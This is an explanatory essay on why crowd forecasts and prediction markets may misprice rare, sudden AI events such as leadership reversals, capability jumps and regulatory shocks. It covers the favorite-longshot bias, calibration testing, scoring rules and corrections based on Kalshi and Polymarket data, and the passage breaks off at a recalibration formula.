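# How crowd forecasts misprice rare, sudden events in AI development

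## Crowd probabilities and what it means to misprice a rare event

A crowd forecast is a probability that many people produce together. It can be a market price, set by people buying and selling claims on the event, or a single figure that a website calculates from the probabilities people submit. Crowds of both kinds now forecast artificial intelligence in some detail. Anyone can look up the current probability that a certain lab's chief executive leaves by December, or that a government restricts a certain model by spring. Many of these probabilities are low, such as 2% or 8%.

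Low probabilities like these are hard to use because a reader can't tell from the number alone whether it is accurate. A crowd's 8% may be right, or the crowd may habitually give 8% to events that happen 3% or 15% of the time. Researchers have studied such errors mostly in horse races, sports, elections and the weather, where there are many outcomes to check forecasts against. Sudden events in AI are few, so a reader who wants to correct an AI forecast has to use findings from those other fields and judge how well they apply.

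### How a contract pays and how its price becomes a probability

Prediction markets trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Kalshi, an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms, both work this way. Traders set the prices, not the companies. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* gives an example in which one person pays 70 cents for Yes, another pays 30 cents for No, and whoever is right collects the combined dollar.

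A buyer who pays 8 cents for a Yes contract gains 92 cents if the event happens and loses 8 cents otherwise. If the true chance is q, the average profit in dollars is 0.92q − 0.08(1 − q), which simplifies to q − 0.08. Before fees, buying Yes is therefore profitable on average when the chance is above 8%, and buying No is profitable when it is below. Traders who act on this push the price toward the point where neither side looks like a bargain, which is why people read 8 cents as 8%. Kalshi's *How to read probabilities* gives roughly this account. Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook* states more bluntly that the price "directly represents the market's belief" in the outcome.

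A prediction market often has more than one price for the same event. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) reproduces a Kalshi market on US inflation in April 2025, six days before the official figure came out. On the contract for a monthly rate above 0.3%, Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72 cents, so buying both cost $1.04 for a guaranteed payout of $1. The highest bid for Yes was 28 cents. The crowd's probability was therefore somewhere from 28% to 32%, and only $33.60 worth of Yes contracts was on sale at 32 cents.

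Polymarket displays a contract's probability as the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, unless the gap is wider than 10 cents, in which case it shows the price of the last trade. The midpoint does little harm for contracts in the middle of the scale, but it can mislead for longshots. If the best buyer of a longshot offers 1 cent and the best seller wants 9, the site shows 5%, even though nobody may ever have traded at 5 cents or would want to.

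In the 2000s, the economist Charles Manski raised a theoretical concern that even an undistorted price need not equal what traders believe on average. His model assumes that traders don't mind risk and stake everything they have on the side they prefer. In that model, as Bürgi and colleagues summarize it, a price p is compatible with any average belief from p² to 2p − p². For an 8-cent contract, that range is 0.6% to 15.4%, which would make the price nearly worthless as a guide to traders' average belief.

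Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered that Manski had picked the most extreme case. They gave traders logarithmic utility, meaning that an extra dollar matters less to a person the more that person already has. Such a trader buys in proportion to the gap between belief and price. Purchases and sales then balance only when the price equals the average belief (weighted by wealth, if richer traders hold different views). Under other attitudes to risk, the price differs from the average, typically by no more than a percentage point when opinions are moderately spread. The difference is largest near $0 and $1, and contracts on rare events trade near $0, where one percentage point is half the price of a 2-cent contract.

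### Platforms where no one stakes money

On Metaculus, forecasters enter probabilities instead of trading contracts. The site publishes a "community prediction", which Metaculus describes as the median of those forecasts with more weight on recent ones. Metaculus staff decide how questions resolve. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, people take part for places on accuracy leaderboards, for medals and some cash prizes, and because they enjoy being right. A forecaster who thinks a 3% probability should be 1% can enter 1% without putting up any money, but one entry will hardly move the median. On a real-money market, the same person would have to put up about 97 cents per contract to bet against the event, but a large enough order would move the price.

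Manifold works like a market, but its users trade in a play currency called mana. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, users start with 1,000 mana and can never turn it into cash. A program called an automated market maker is always available to trade and changes the price with each purchase, so a question can have a probability even when only a handful of people have looked at it. Anyone can write a question, and its author normally decides the outcome; moderators intervene only in exceptional cases. The site also ran a cash version for a while, but Manifold's chief executive told investors in 2025 that it had shut that version down and returned to play money.

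Good Judgment Open grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments and, like Metaculus, asks for probabilities directly. According to the essay *Forecasting rules and their flaws*, it scores people against the community's average Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that a forecaster can maximize a relative score without making the crowd more accurate, and gives the extreme case of someone who opens puppet accounts and fills them with bad forecasts to look good by comparison.

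These differences affect how to read a low probability. On Kalshi, 3% is a price at which someone has bet, or offered to bet, real money. On Metaculus it is the median of many forecasts, and on Manifold it may be left over from a few small bets in play money.

### Calibration and the favorite-longshot bias

On the evening of November 5, 2024, contracts on the US presidential election traded near 62 cents. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) uses that price to explain calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a market is well calibrated, contracts at 62 cents pay out about 62% of the time. Calibration and mispricing both describe groups of forecasts. A crowd overprices a class of events if it gives them a higher probability than the rate at which they happen, and underprices them if it gives a lower one. Mispricing rare events means doing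 either systematically.

A crowd's forecasts can be accurate overall and still be wrong at very low probabilities. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) makes this point about election markets, which beat the polls over long horizons but still need to be checked for errors near 0% and 100%. Longshots here are contracts priced below 10 cents.

The best-known error at that end of the scale is the favorite-longshot bias, in which low-priced bets return less per dollar than high-priced ones. In *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (1949), Griffith grouped the horses from 1,386 races by their odds. Horses at long odds won less often than the money bet on them implied, and horses at short odds won more often, with the crossover at a probability of about 16%. The size of the bias varies widely. On Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues found that buyers of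 contracts under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. On Polymarket, even the sign of the average return on longshots depends on how the contracts are weighted, according to *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026). *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found the reverse pattern in some betting on baseball and ice hockey, so longshots are not always overpriced.

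### Why one surprise proves nothing

Griffith had to judge groups of horses rather than single races, because one result is not enough to tell whether a price was wrong. A contract at 5 cents that pays out may have been priced correctly, since events with a true chance of 5% happen one time in twenty. A person who follows twenty unrelated contracts of this kind, all correctly priced, has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one pay out.

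The surprise carries a little information. Suppose the market gives events of this class a 5% chance, and a critic thinks they happen 10% of the time. The event was twice as likely on the critic's view as on the market's, so it should double the odds that the critic is right. Each 5-cent contract that expires without the event shifts the odds back toward the market, but only by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. It takes about thirteen of these to cancel the surprise, and hardly anyone counts them, while the surprise gets written about.

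### Why the error matters as a ratio

If the crowd says 4% and the true probability is 1%, it is off by three percentage points, an error that would matter little in the middle of the scale but matters a lot near zero. Someone who pays 53 cents for a contract worth 50 gets back about 94 cents on the dollar on average, while someone who pays 4 cents for a contract worth 1 gets back only 25. The error also matters to anyone who uses the forecast to prepare. If an event would cost a company $10 million and the company cares only about average cost, full protection is worth up to $100,000 at 1% and up to $400,000 at 4%.

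Some scoring rules hide errors in the probabilities of rare events. An error worsens a forecaster's Brier score, on average, by the square of its size, so stating 1% when the truth is 4% is penalized as much as stating 50% when the truth is 53%. A platform can therefore report an excellent average Brier score while its probabilities for rare events are wrong by a factor of four. The logarithmic score, which an older Metaculus explanation presents alongside the Brier score, is the logarithm of the probability assigned to whatever happened. Under that rule, the penalty for the first error is about fourteen times as large as the penalty for the second.

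### Events that arrive in one step

Many rare events give warning. A record flood follows days of rain, and the price of a contract on it would rise with the river. A discontinuous event happens in one step, with little sign of it in the preceding trend. The term describes the event, not the contract, since every contract jumps to $1 or $0 in the end. If a model's test scores have been rising by two points a month and finally cross 90%, the contract on 90% pays out all at once, but the event isn't discontinuous because forecasters could have predicted it by extending the trend.

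Crowds have made forecasts about three kinds of discontinuous event in AI, which can be studied separately. Leadership reversals are the abrupt removal or return of the people in charge. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and agreed within five days to take him back. Capability jumps are advances well off the earlier trend. In January 2016, Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player on a full-sized board, which many specialists had thought was about a decade away. Regulatory shocks are government acts that few people outside the government expected, such as the order blocking ChatGPT that Italy's data protection authority issued at the end of March 2023.

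How sudden an event is depends partly on what the observer knows. OpenAI's directors knew more than the public on the Thursday before they fired Sam Altman, and someone inside DeepMind could have forecast the Go result very well. Crowd forecasters mostly rely on public information. Large studies of market prices also offer little direct evidence about AI events. Le, for example, worked with 353 million trades but sorts Kalshi's contracts into sports, politics, crypto, finance, weather and entertainment, with no separate category for AI.

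### The hazard rate

The right price for a discontinuous event keeps changing even if there is no news for months, because less time is left for the event to happen. Forecasters can calculate this change from the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet.

Take an invented contract that pays $1 if a certain lab's chief executive leaves within a year, and suppose that it trades at 12 cents. If the monthly hazard h stays the same all year, the executive survives twelve months in the job with probability (1 − h)¹², and the price puts that at 88%. Solving gives h = 1 − 0.88^(1/12), or about 1.06% a month. (Dividing 12% by twelve gives 1%, which is close enough here. The shortcut fails for likely events: a 90% chance within a year works out at about 17.5% a month, and not 7.5%.)

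Six months later nothing has happened. At the same monthly hazard, the contract should now trade at 1 − 0.88^(6/12), or about 6 cents. If it trades at 10 cents instead, the price has fallen since January but the implied risk has risen, to about 1.7% a month. A reader who compares only the two prices will conclude that the executive is safer.

The calculation assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the year, which is often doubtful for AI events. Boards meet on certain dates, companies release models in bursts, and legislatures have sessions. If nearly all of the risk to this executive came from one board vote in November, the correct price would stay close to 12 cents until the vote and then go to $1 or almost nothing.

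## Testing whether rare events are mispriced

To find out whether a crowd misprices sudden AI events, a tester needs to first list the questions, then collect one forecast for each, and then record the outcomes. Suppose, for example, that at the start of every quarter the tester asks whether the chief executive of each of the ten largest AI labs will leave before the quarter ends. That makes forty questions a year. If the crowd gives each departure a 3% chance, it implies a chance of a little over 11% that a given executive will leave within a full year.

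The tester has to fix the list of questions before learning any outcome and keep every question on it, including the dull ones. Every forecast should also come from the same point in its question's life, such as noon on the second day of the quarter. Reading each price a month before its question resolves would bias the test, because a question with a deadline resolves early if the event happens and at the deadline if it doesn't. For the earlier 12-cent contract on a chief executive leaving within a year, assuming a constant hazard, the price a month before resolution is about 7 cents if the executive leaves at the end of June and about 1 cent if the executive stays. Across many such contracts, the 1-cent ones would almost never pay out and the 7-cent ones always would, even though the crowd had made no mistake.

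At the end of the year, the tester adds up the forecasts and compares the sum with the number of departures. Forty forecasts of 3% add up to 1.2, so if the crowd is right, one or two departures is typical, and about 30% of years have none. This method also works for a mix of 1%, 4% and 8% forecasts. The tester then has to estimate how far the true rate could be from the observed one, and with forty questions the gap could be very large.

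### How many questions it takes

Suppose executives really leave at twice the forecast rate, 6% a quarter. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, derives how many trials it takes to tell one proportion from another. The usual choice is a two-sided 5% test, which wrongly accuses an accurate crowd one time in twenty, with 80% power, which means catching the real error four times in five. The number of questions is then

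n = [(1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97) + 0.84 × √(0.06 × 0.94)) / 0.03]² ≈ 317,

or about 320 independent questions. At forty a year, that takes eight years.

With only forty questions, it would take at least five departures to reject the 3% forecast. If the true rate were 6%, five or more departures would occur in only about 9% of years. The true rate would have to be about 16%, more than five times the forecast, for one year's test to detect the error 80% of the time.

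| Departures in forty questions | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.1% to 13% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.6% to 17% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 1.6% to 20% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 4.2% to 27% |

A year with no departures is weaker evidence of overpricing than it seems. If n independent questions each have probability p of an event, the chance that none of them has an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For forty questions the bound is 7.5%, so a year without a departure can't show that 3% was too high. Lowering the bound to 3% would require about 100 questions in a row without an event, and lowering it to 1% would require about 300.

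Errors in recording whether an event happened also distort results more when the event is rare. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers test AI forecasting systems, but most of the problems it describes also affect tests of human crowds. It cites an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool decides the outcomes. If 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly and the event really happens 2% of the time, the recorded rate will be about 3%.

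### Many contracts on one event

The figures so far assume that the questions are independent, but a market crash or a new law could unseat several executives in the same quarter. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Forty questions in eight groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5, carry about as much information as thirteen independent ones. If none of the forty events happens, the upper bound therefore rises from 7.5% to about 22%.

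Markets often list dozens of contracts on a single event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals and a question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the candidates. A better-informed forecaster might give 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom becomes pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. That forecaster looks badly calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. But all hundred questions depend on the same conclave, and one conclave is far too little evidence to judge either forecaster.

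A tester should give each event the same total weight, however many contracts it has. On Polymarket, the choice of weighting can reverse the sign of the average return on longshots.

The link between questions may also be less obvious than in a conclave. In September 2024, many questions about US policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. A forecaster who assumed one winner had roughly an even chance of appearing highly skilled on all of them. AI questions have the same problem, since one strong model can settle a dozen benchmark questions in a week.

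### Choosing questions by their outcomes

Many surprises don't prove mispricing any more than a single surprise does. Looking only at the 5-cent contracts that paid out will make anyone who forecast 50% seem more accurate than the market, even if every price was right.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show how misleading it can be to judge forecasts only on extreme outcomes. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each partly predictable, and compared a forecaster who knew the predictable part with an "extremist" who knew it too but added 2.5 to every forecast, a huge error given that the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. Over all the outcomes, the extremist's average squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the other forecaster. Among outcomes in the top 5%, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. The reversal disappears when outcomes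 are highly predictable, but sudden AI events are not. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping by the forecast and never by the outcome, which here means looking at all the 5-cent contracts together, whether or not they paid.

Judging forecasters only after disasters also rewards them for exaggerating, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out, because nobody checks the false alarms. Forecasters who don't exaggerate can be punished severely. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were not finally cleared until 2015.

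A tester can also select on outcomes by accident. Suppose a hundred questions on a platform each ask whether some event will happen by the end of 2030, and four of the events have happened by December 2026. Someone who downloads every resolved question that month will get those four and none of the other ninety-six. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, needed no real forecasting from anyone who knew they had already resolved. A tester can avoid this by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

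Questions written after the fact are worse. Some researchers generate them from old news articles, which seldom report that nothing happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a specific block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, and Paleka and colleagues judge that over 90% of the dataset's questions have the same problem.

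Live questions have a milder version of the problem. People write a question about a chief executive when rumors start, and by then the chance of a departure is already higher than usual. After a famous dismissal such as Sam Altman's, they may write questions about other executives, most of whom stay. So executives who are the subject of questions can leave more or less often than executives in general. A fixed template, like the list of ten labs, avoids both distortions, though the tester may have to pay people to forecast questions that no platform carries.

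Calibration records leave out shocks that nobody asked about. If no platform carried a question in March 2023 about Italy blocking ChatGPT, for example, that event can't appear in any record. A crowd could be perfectly calibrated on the questions it was asked and still have made no forecast for most of the year's shocks. Adding up the prices of listed contracts will therefore understate the chance of some shock occurring, but I don't think this is a reason to distrust an 8% price on a question that somebody did ask.

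People also choose questions based on what they enjoy forecasting. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters that takes questions from several platforms, includes 914 from Polymarket, of which 468 are about sports and 15 are about science and technology. Good calibration across a whole platform may therefore be very weak evidence of good calibration on its AI questions.

### Scoring a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 4%

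Platforms usually publish average scores instead of event counts, and the Brier score barely changes when forecasters misprice rare events. If a type of event happens 4% of the time, a forecaster who always says 4% averages 0.0384, and one who always says 1% averages 0.0393, which is only 2.3% worse. Under the logarithmic score, with the sign flipped so that lower is better, the averages are 0.168 and 0.194, so the second forecaster is 15% worse.

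The reason is that the two scoring rules give different penalties when the event occurs. The Brier penalty is then 0.92 for the forecaster who said 4% and 0.98 for the one who said 1%, and it can never exceed 1. The logarithmic penalties are 3.2 and 4.6, and they grow without limit as the forecast approaches zero.

Mixing rare events with ordinary questions hides the error further. Paleka and colleagues imagine fifty questions with a 50% base rate and fifty about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but only guesses on the other questions averages a Brier score of 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but is moderately good at the other questions averages about 0.1, which is better because lower Brier scores are more accurate.

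The Brier score also penalizes rounding small probabilities down to zero only lightly. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true probability is 4%, for example, a forecast of 0% scores better on average than a forecast of 9%. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes that the rule encourages forecasts that are too close to zero. This seems slightly unfair, since forecasters still get the best expected score by stating the true probability. But for a reader who cares about being caught unprepared, the logarithmic score is the better choice.

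The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% if the event happens, or if someone wrongly rules that it did. When rulings contain errors, a forecaster can score better by staying away from 0% and 100% than by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score also doesn't make up for a small sample, such as forty questions. If two forecasters each give one fixed probability for every question, then under either scoring rule the gap between their scores depends only on how many of the events happened.

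### When the forecast is a quantity

Some AI forecasting questions call for a quantity instead of a yes or no. For example, a crowd might assign probabilities to every possible gain in the top score on a benchmark by June. For these questions, average scores are an even poorer guide to how well the crowd forecasts extremes. Under any proper scoring rule (one that gives the best expected score to the true distribution), a forecast can get the extremes badly wrong and still have an expected score as close to the best as one likes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proves that using several scoring rules together doesn't solve the problem.

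They propose checking the tail directly, by picking a high threshold t and splitting the forecast in two:

P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) × P(Y > t + x, given that Y > t).

The first factor measures whether outcomes exceed the threshold as often as forecast. The tester divides the number of outcomes above the threshold by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it, and the ratio should be close to 1. For yes-or-no questions this is the whole test, and it is the same as comparing actual departures with the expected 1.2.

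Tail calibration also tests the other factor, severity. Suppose the crowd gives a 10% chance to a gain of more than 20 points and a 2% chance to a gain of more than 30, and the actual gain is 30. That outcome is at the 80th percentile of the crowd's distribution for gains above 20, since (0.98 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0.80. Across many forecasts where the actual gain passes the threshold, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they bunch near 100, the crowd underestimates how big the large jumps are, even if it correctly predicts how often they happen.

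Allen and colleagues tried this on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts from 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected the raw forecasts in two ways, using either the logistic distribution or one designed for extremes. The logistic version was about 1% more accurate by the usual average score, but it gave far too little probability to heavy rain, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked the wrong model for flood warnings. The other version did much better for heavy rain. It still failed three of six formal tests at the 5% level, though with so much data even small errors can cause a failure.

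Hannaoui's *A Primer on Tail Calibration* explains that a higher threshold describes the extremes better but leaves fewer observations above it. The highest rainfall threshold, 15 millimeters, still left roughly 400. AI forecasters have less data. If a tester has forty forecasts of benchmark gains and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile, two remain.

### The dispute over extreme losses

A yes-or-no contract pays the same dollar whether the event turns out mild or ruinous. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risk, and Philip Tetlock distinguished such "binaries" from "vanilla" exposures, whose size varies, in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). They later fell out over what follows from this distinction.

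Let P be the probability that a loss exceeds some large threshold K. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, shows that the expected loss from such events is larger than the natural estimate, K × P, by a factor that depends on how losses are distributed. If losses follow a normal distribution and P is 1%, the factor is only 1.14. If they follow a Pareto distribution, where the chance of a loss above x is proportional to x^(−α), the factor is α/(α − 1). This is about 7 when α = 1.16, which corresponds to the familiar rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, and it grows without limit as α falls toward 1.

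Suppose a contract on an AI accident costing more than $1 billion trades at 1 cent. K × P, the threshold times the probability, is $10 million. The expected loss is about $11 million under the normal distribution and about $73 million under the Pareto one, but the contract's price is 1 cent in both cases. Taleb's example of a firm hurt by this difference is Morgan Stanley, which foresaw the 2007 fall in US real estate and bet against it. Its position would make money in a mild decline but lose money in a severe one, and the bank lost $10 billion.

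Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) went further in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, a paper about COVID-19. They put α for pandemic deaths below 1, which makes the theoretical average infinite, and called using forecasting tournaments for such risks a "masquerade". They were criticizing Tetlock's work with superforecasters, people selected for exceptional records in earlier tournaments.

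Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that estimating extreme risks "never was the goal". The US intelligence community had wanted better short-run forecasts of geopolitical events, so its question writers chose events that they thought had a 10% to 90% chance. On more than 400 such questions, the program's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors and control groups. They concede that nobody had tested whether the same methods work for extreme risks, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink toward zero as events get rarer. But they also argue that probabilities are unavoidable, because society can't prepare for every imagined disaster, and choosing among them takes at least an implicit judgment of how likely they are. A president who had raised their estimate of the chance of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to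 10% in the fall of 2019 might have acted differently.

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) rejected the suggestion that the two approaches complement each other. They wrote that skill at forecasting P "provides no information" about the expected loss, and asked what practical difference it would make to refine an estimate of the chance of conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%.

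A small change in probability probably doesn't matter much, but a change from 1% to 10% does, and "no information" is too strong. In Taleb's own Pareto formula, the expected loss is K × P times a constant for a given α above 1, so a tenfold error in P produces a tenfold error in the expected loss. The price doesn't reveal α, which is a serious problem for someone deciding how much to spend on protection. A buyer deciding whether an 8-cent contract is too expensive doesn't need α, since the contract pays exactly $1. More important to that buyer, Tetlock and colleagues concede that the superforecasters earned their record on questions in the 10% to 90% range. That record is weak evidence of how well they would do at 2%.

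## Correcting a market price for the favorite-longshot bias

Prediction markets have a far longer record at low probabilities than forecasting tournaments do. On Polymarket alone, traders made about 100 million purchases below 10 cents in contracts that have since resolved. A reader can use that record to correct an 8-cent price on an AI event, but the corrected probability ranges from 1.4% to 8.3%, depending on the study and how its results are averaged.

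### Kalshi prices in the last ten days

Bürgi and colleagues collected Kalshi trades from the exchange's opening in 2021 until April 2025. They kept contracts that stayed open for at least 24 hours, had at least $1,000 of trading and ended with a bid-ask spread of no more than 20 cents. That left 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events. For each contract, they took the last price before closing and any available prices at 24-hour intervals before that, going back up to ten days. Counting the Yes and No sides of each trade, they had 313,972 prices, a third of them at 10 cents or less.

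Buyers in that cheapest band lost over 60% on average, after fees. Losses shrank as prices rose, and buyers who paid more than 50 cents made small profits. Across all prices, the average return was about −20% before fees, even though one trader's loss is another's gain before fees, because the average counts each purchase equally, whatever its price. If one trader buys Yes for 8 cents, another buys No for 92 cents, and the event doesn't happen, the Yes buyer loses 100% and the No buyer gains 8.7%. The average return is about −46%, although the No buyer gained the same 8 cents that the Yes buyer lost.

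Every Kalshi trade has a maker, who posts an offer, and a taker, who accepts it. Makers lost 9.64% on average and takers lost 31.46%, including fees, which only takers paid at the time. Both groups did worst on cheap contracts, but makers who paid 50 cents or more earned 2.6%.

A loss of over 60% seems to imply that an 8-cent contract is worth about 3 cents. That would be too harsh, because the figure is an average over everything from 1 to 10 cents, and a small shortfall in payouts is a much larger share of a 1-cent price than of an 8-cent one. Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the Yes contracts, which gives an estimate for each price. In cents, before fees,

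average profit = −1.736 + 0.034 × price.

At 8 cents the line gives a loss of 1.46 cents, so these contracts should pay out about 6.5% of the time. At 2 cents it gives a payout probability of 0.3%, and below about 1.7 cents the probability is negative, so the line is useless for the cheapest contracts.

The estimate at 8 cents is fairly stable. Bürgi and colleagues fitted separate lines for the closing price and for each of the ten days before, which give an 8-cent contract a 6.3% to 7.0% chance. Their estimates by subject range from 5.4% in entertainment to 7.3% in economics, with politics at 6.3%. They see some evidence that the bias weakened in 2025, when the coefficient on price fell to 0.021. But the 2025 line still gives 6.3% at 8 cents, no closer to the price than in earlier years. It differs at higher prices, where it shows Yes contracts overpriced up to about 88 cents, compared with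 51 cents for the whole sample.

All of these prices come from the last ten days of a contract. Many AI contracts run for months, and an estimate from the final days may not apply to them.

### Three averages from the same Polymarket purchases

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* covers 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. For each purchase in a resolved contract, the study compares the price with the final payout, assuming the buyer held the contract until it resolved and paid no fees. Purchases below 10 cents cost buyers $273.6 million in total. These include some No contracts, since a person who pays 8 cents for No on a near-certain event is also buying a longshot.

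The same purchases produce three different average returns.

| What counts equally | Average return below 10 cents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent (pooled) | −19.35% | −46.99% to +8.30% |
| Each contract | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% |
| Each event | +4.09% | +1.29% to +6.90% |

The pooled return is the return on the average dollar spent on longshots. A few heavily traded events dominate it, so its interval is wide and includes zero. Without the ten largest events, the loss shrinks to 10.6%.

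Polymarket groups related contracts into events. The 2024 presidential election, for example, is an event with a separate contract for each candidate. The contract-weighted return is roughly what someone would have earned by spending the same amount on longshots in every contract. The event-weighted return is the equivalent for someone who spent the same amount on every event, however many contracts it contained.

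Events with many contracts explain nearly all of the difference between −6.30% and +4.09%. Those with more than 25 contracts make up less than 1% of events but supply 15% of the contracts, and longshots in them lost 34% on average. Counting by event instead of by contract removes their large influence on the result. The drop from +4.09% to −19.35% occurs because people spent most heavily on longshots in events where longshots did badly.

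Longshots lost 2.34% in events with a single contract, the form many AI questions take. In events with two to five contracts, they gained about 40% when each contract counted equally. Overpricing therefore does not always increase with the number of contracts in an event.

Counting by event makes statistical sense because related contracts are not independent evidence. But crypto and sports supply over 90% of Polymarket's events, and the study breaks returns down by subject only for the other two weightings. The +4.09% figure is therefore poor evidence about AI longshots, though it is good evidence that longshots aren't overpriced everywhere.

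The contract-weighted result is also less secure than its narrow interval suggests. Near the end of the data, the only contracts with known outcomes are those that resolved quickly. Restricting the sample to contracts scheduled to close at least 90 days before the data end changes the contract-weighted return from −6.30% to +30.66%. The pooled return is −24.44% under this restriction and stays negative under every other closing-date restriction tested in the study.

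### How longshots can lose money and still be underpriced

With each contract counted equally, longshots on Polymarket lost an average of 6.30%, yet they paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Both results can be true because a contract's return is its pricing error divided by its price, so errors on lower-priced contracts have more effect on the average return.

Suppose half of all longshots cost 1 cent and pay out 0.5% of the time. Their buyers lose 50% on average, and the price is too high by half a percentage point. The other half cost 8 cents and pay out 9% of the time, so their buyers gain 12.5% on average, and the price is too low by one point. The average return across all these contracts is a loss of 18.75%, even though they pay out 0.25 points more often than their prices imply.

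It is risky to apply an average longshot return to an 8-cent contract, because Polymarket's longshot buyers paid an average of only 1.17 cents. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* also reports results for longshot purchases above 2 cents, which are closer to the 8-cent price. For these purchases, the pooled loss is 23.75%, with an interval from 12.81% to 34.69% that no longer includes zero, and the contract-weighted loss is 4.12%.

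The other result comes from comparing prices with outcomes within each price range, counting every contract equally. Prices were too high in every range from 4 cents up to 50 cents, but below 10 cents the error was at most 0.53 percentage points. On that evidence, an 8-cent contract pays out between 7.5% and 8% of the time, so its price needs almost no correction.

The correction also depends on whether the 8 cents is a bid or an offer. With each contract weighted equally, Polymarket buyers who accepted a seller's price lost 31.17% on longshots, while buyers who posted their own bid and waited lost 3.50%. If those losses held at 8 cents, a contract offered at 8 cents would have about a 5.5% chance of paying out, and one with a best bid of 8 cents would have about a 7.7% chance. The gap is much smaller in the pooled figures, where the losses are 22.17% and 17.56%.

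### Results for technology, politics and other subjects

Averages for the whole platform hide large differences between subjects.

| Subject on Polymarket | Return below 10 cents, each contract equal | Pooled return below 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Tech | −20.68% | −18.91% |
| Politics | −16.34% | −46.15% |
| Crypto | −14.84% | −12.63% |
| Culture | −26.49% | −18.78% |
| Finance | −2.62% | −72.40% |
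| Weather | −25.15% | +24.74% |
| Sports | +2.43% | +18.11% |

Politics has the clearest evidence of overpricing among the subjects close to AI. Both of its intervals exclude zero, and the pooled one runs from −68.34% to −23.96%. The large gap between the two averages means that political longshots did worst where people spent the most on them, so a reader has reason to correct the price of a heavily traded political contract by more than that of a lightly traded one.

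Tech longshots lost about a fifth on both averages. The interval is −35.74% to −5.63% for the contract-weighted average and −42.29% to +4.46% for the pooled one, so for dollars spent the study can't rule out that Tech longshots were priced correctly.

Tech is the closest category to AI, but only a loose match. It has 3,647 contracts with longshot purchases, out of 576,084 on the whole platform, and they belong to only about a thousand events. The category labels came with the dataset, and the study doesn't separate AI from the rest of technology. A contract on whether a company will release a new phone by June would presumably count as Tech, although a scheduled product launch has little in common with a sudden breakthrough. Some AI contracts may also be in other categories. For example, a contract on a surprise ban of a model might be under Politics.

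Another problem is that the Tech figure mixes cheap Yes contracts, which are bets that something unlikely will happen, with cheap No contracts, which are often bets that an expected launch will slip. Sudden AI events are nearly always on the Yes side. The Kalshi line avoids this problem because it was fitted to Yes contracts only, but the Kalshi markets in that study don't include technology.

The Tech return is still the best starting point for an AI contract on Polymarket, because the alternatives come from subjects less related to AI. Its interval is wide, so the difference between 19% and 21% isn't very meaningful.

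### Recalibrating a price with a slope

Returns describe what happened to buyers in a price band. Le instead fits a curve to the whole range of prices from 5 to 95 cents, using Kalshi and Polymarket trades up to the end of 2025. The method works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 for a probability of 50% and −2.44 for 8%. The formula is

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price.

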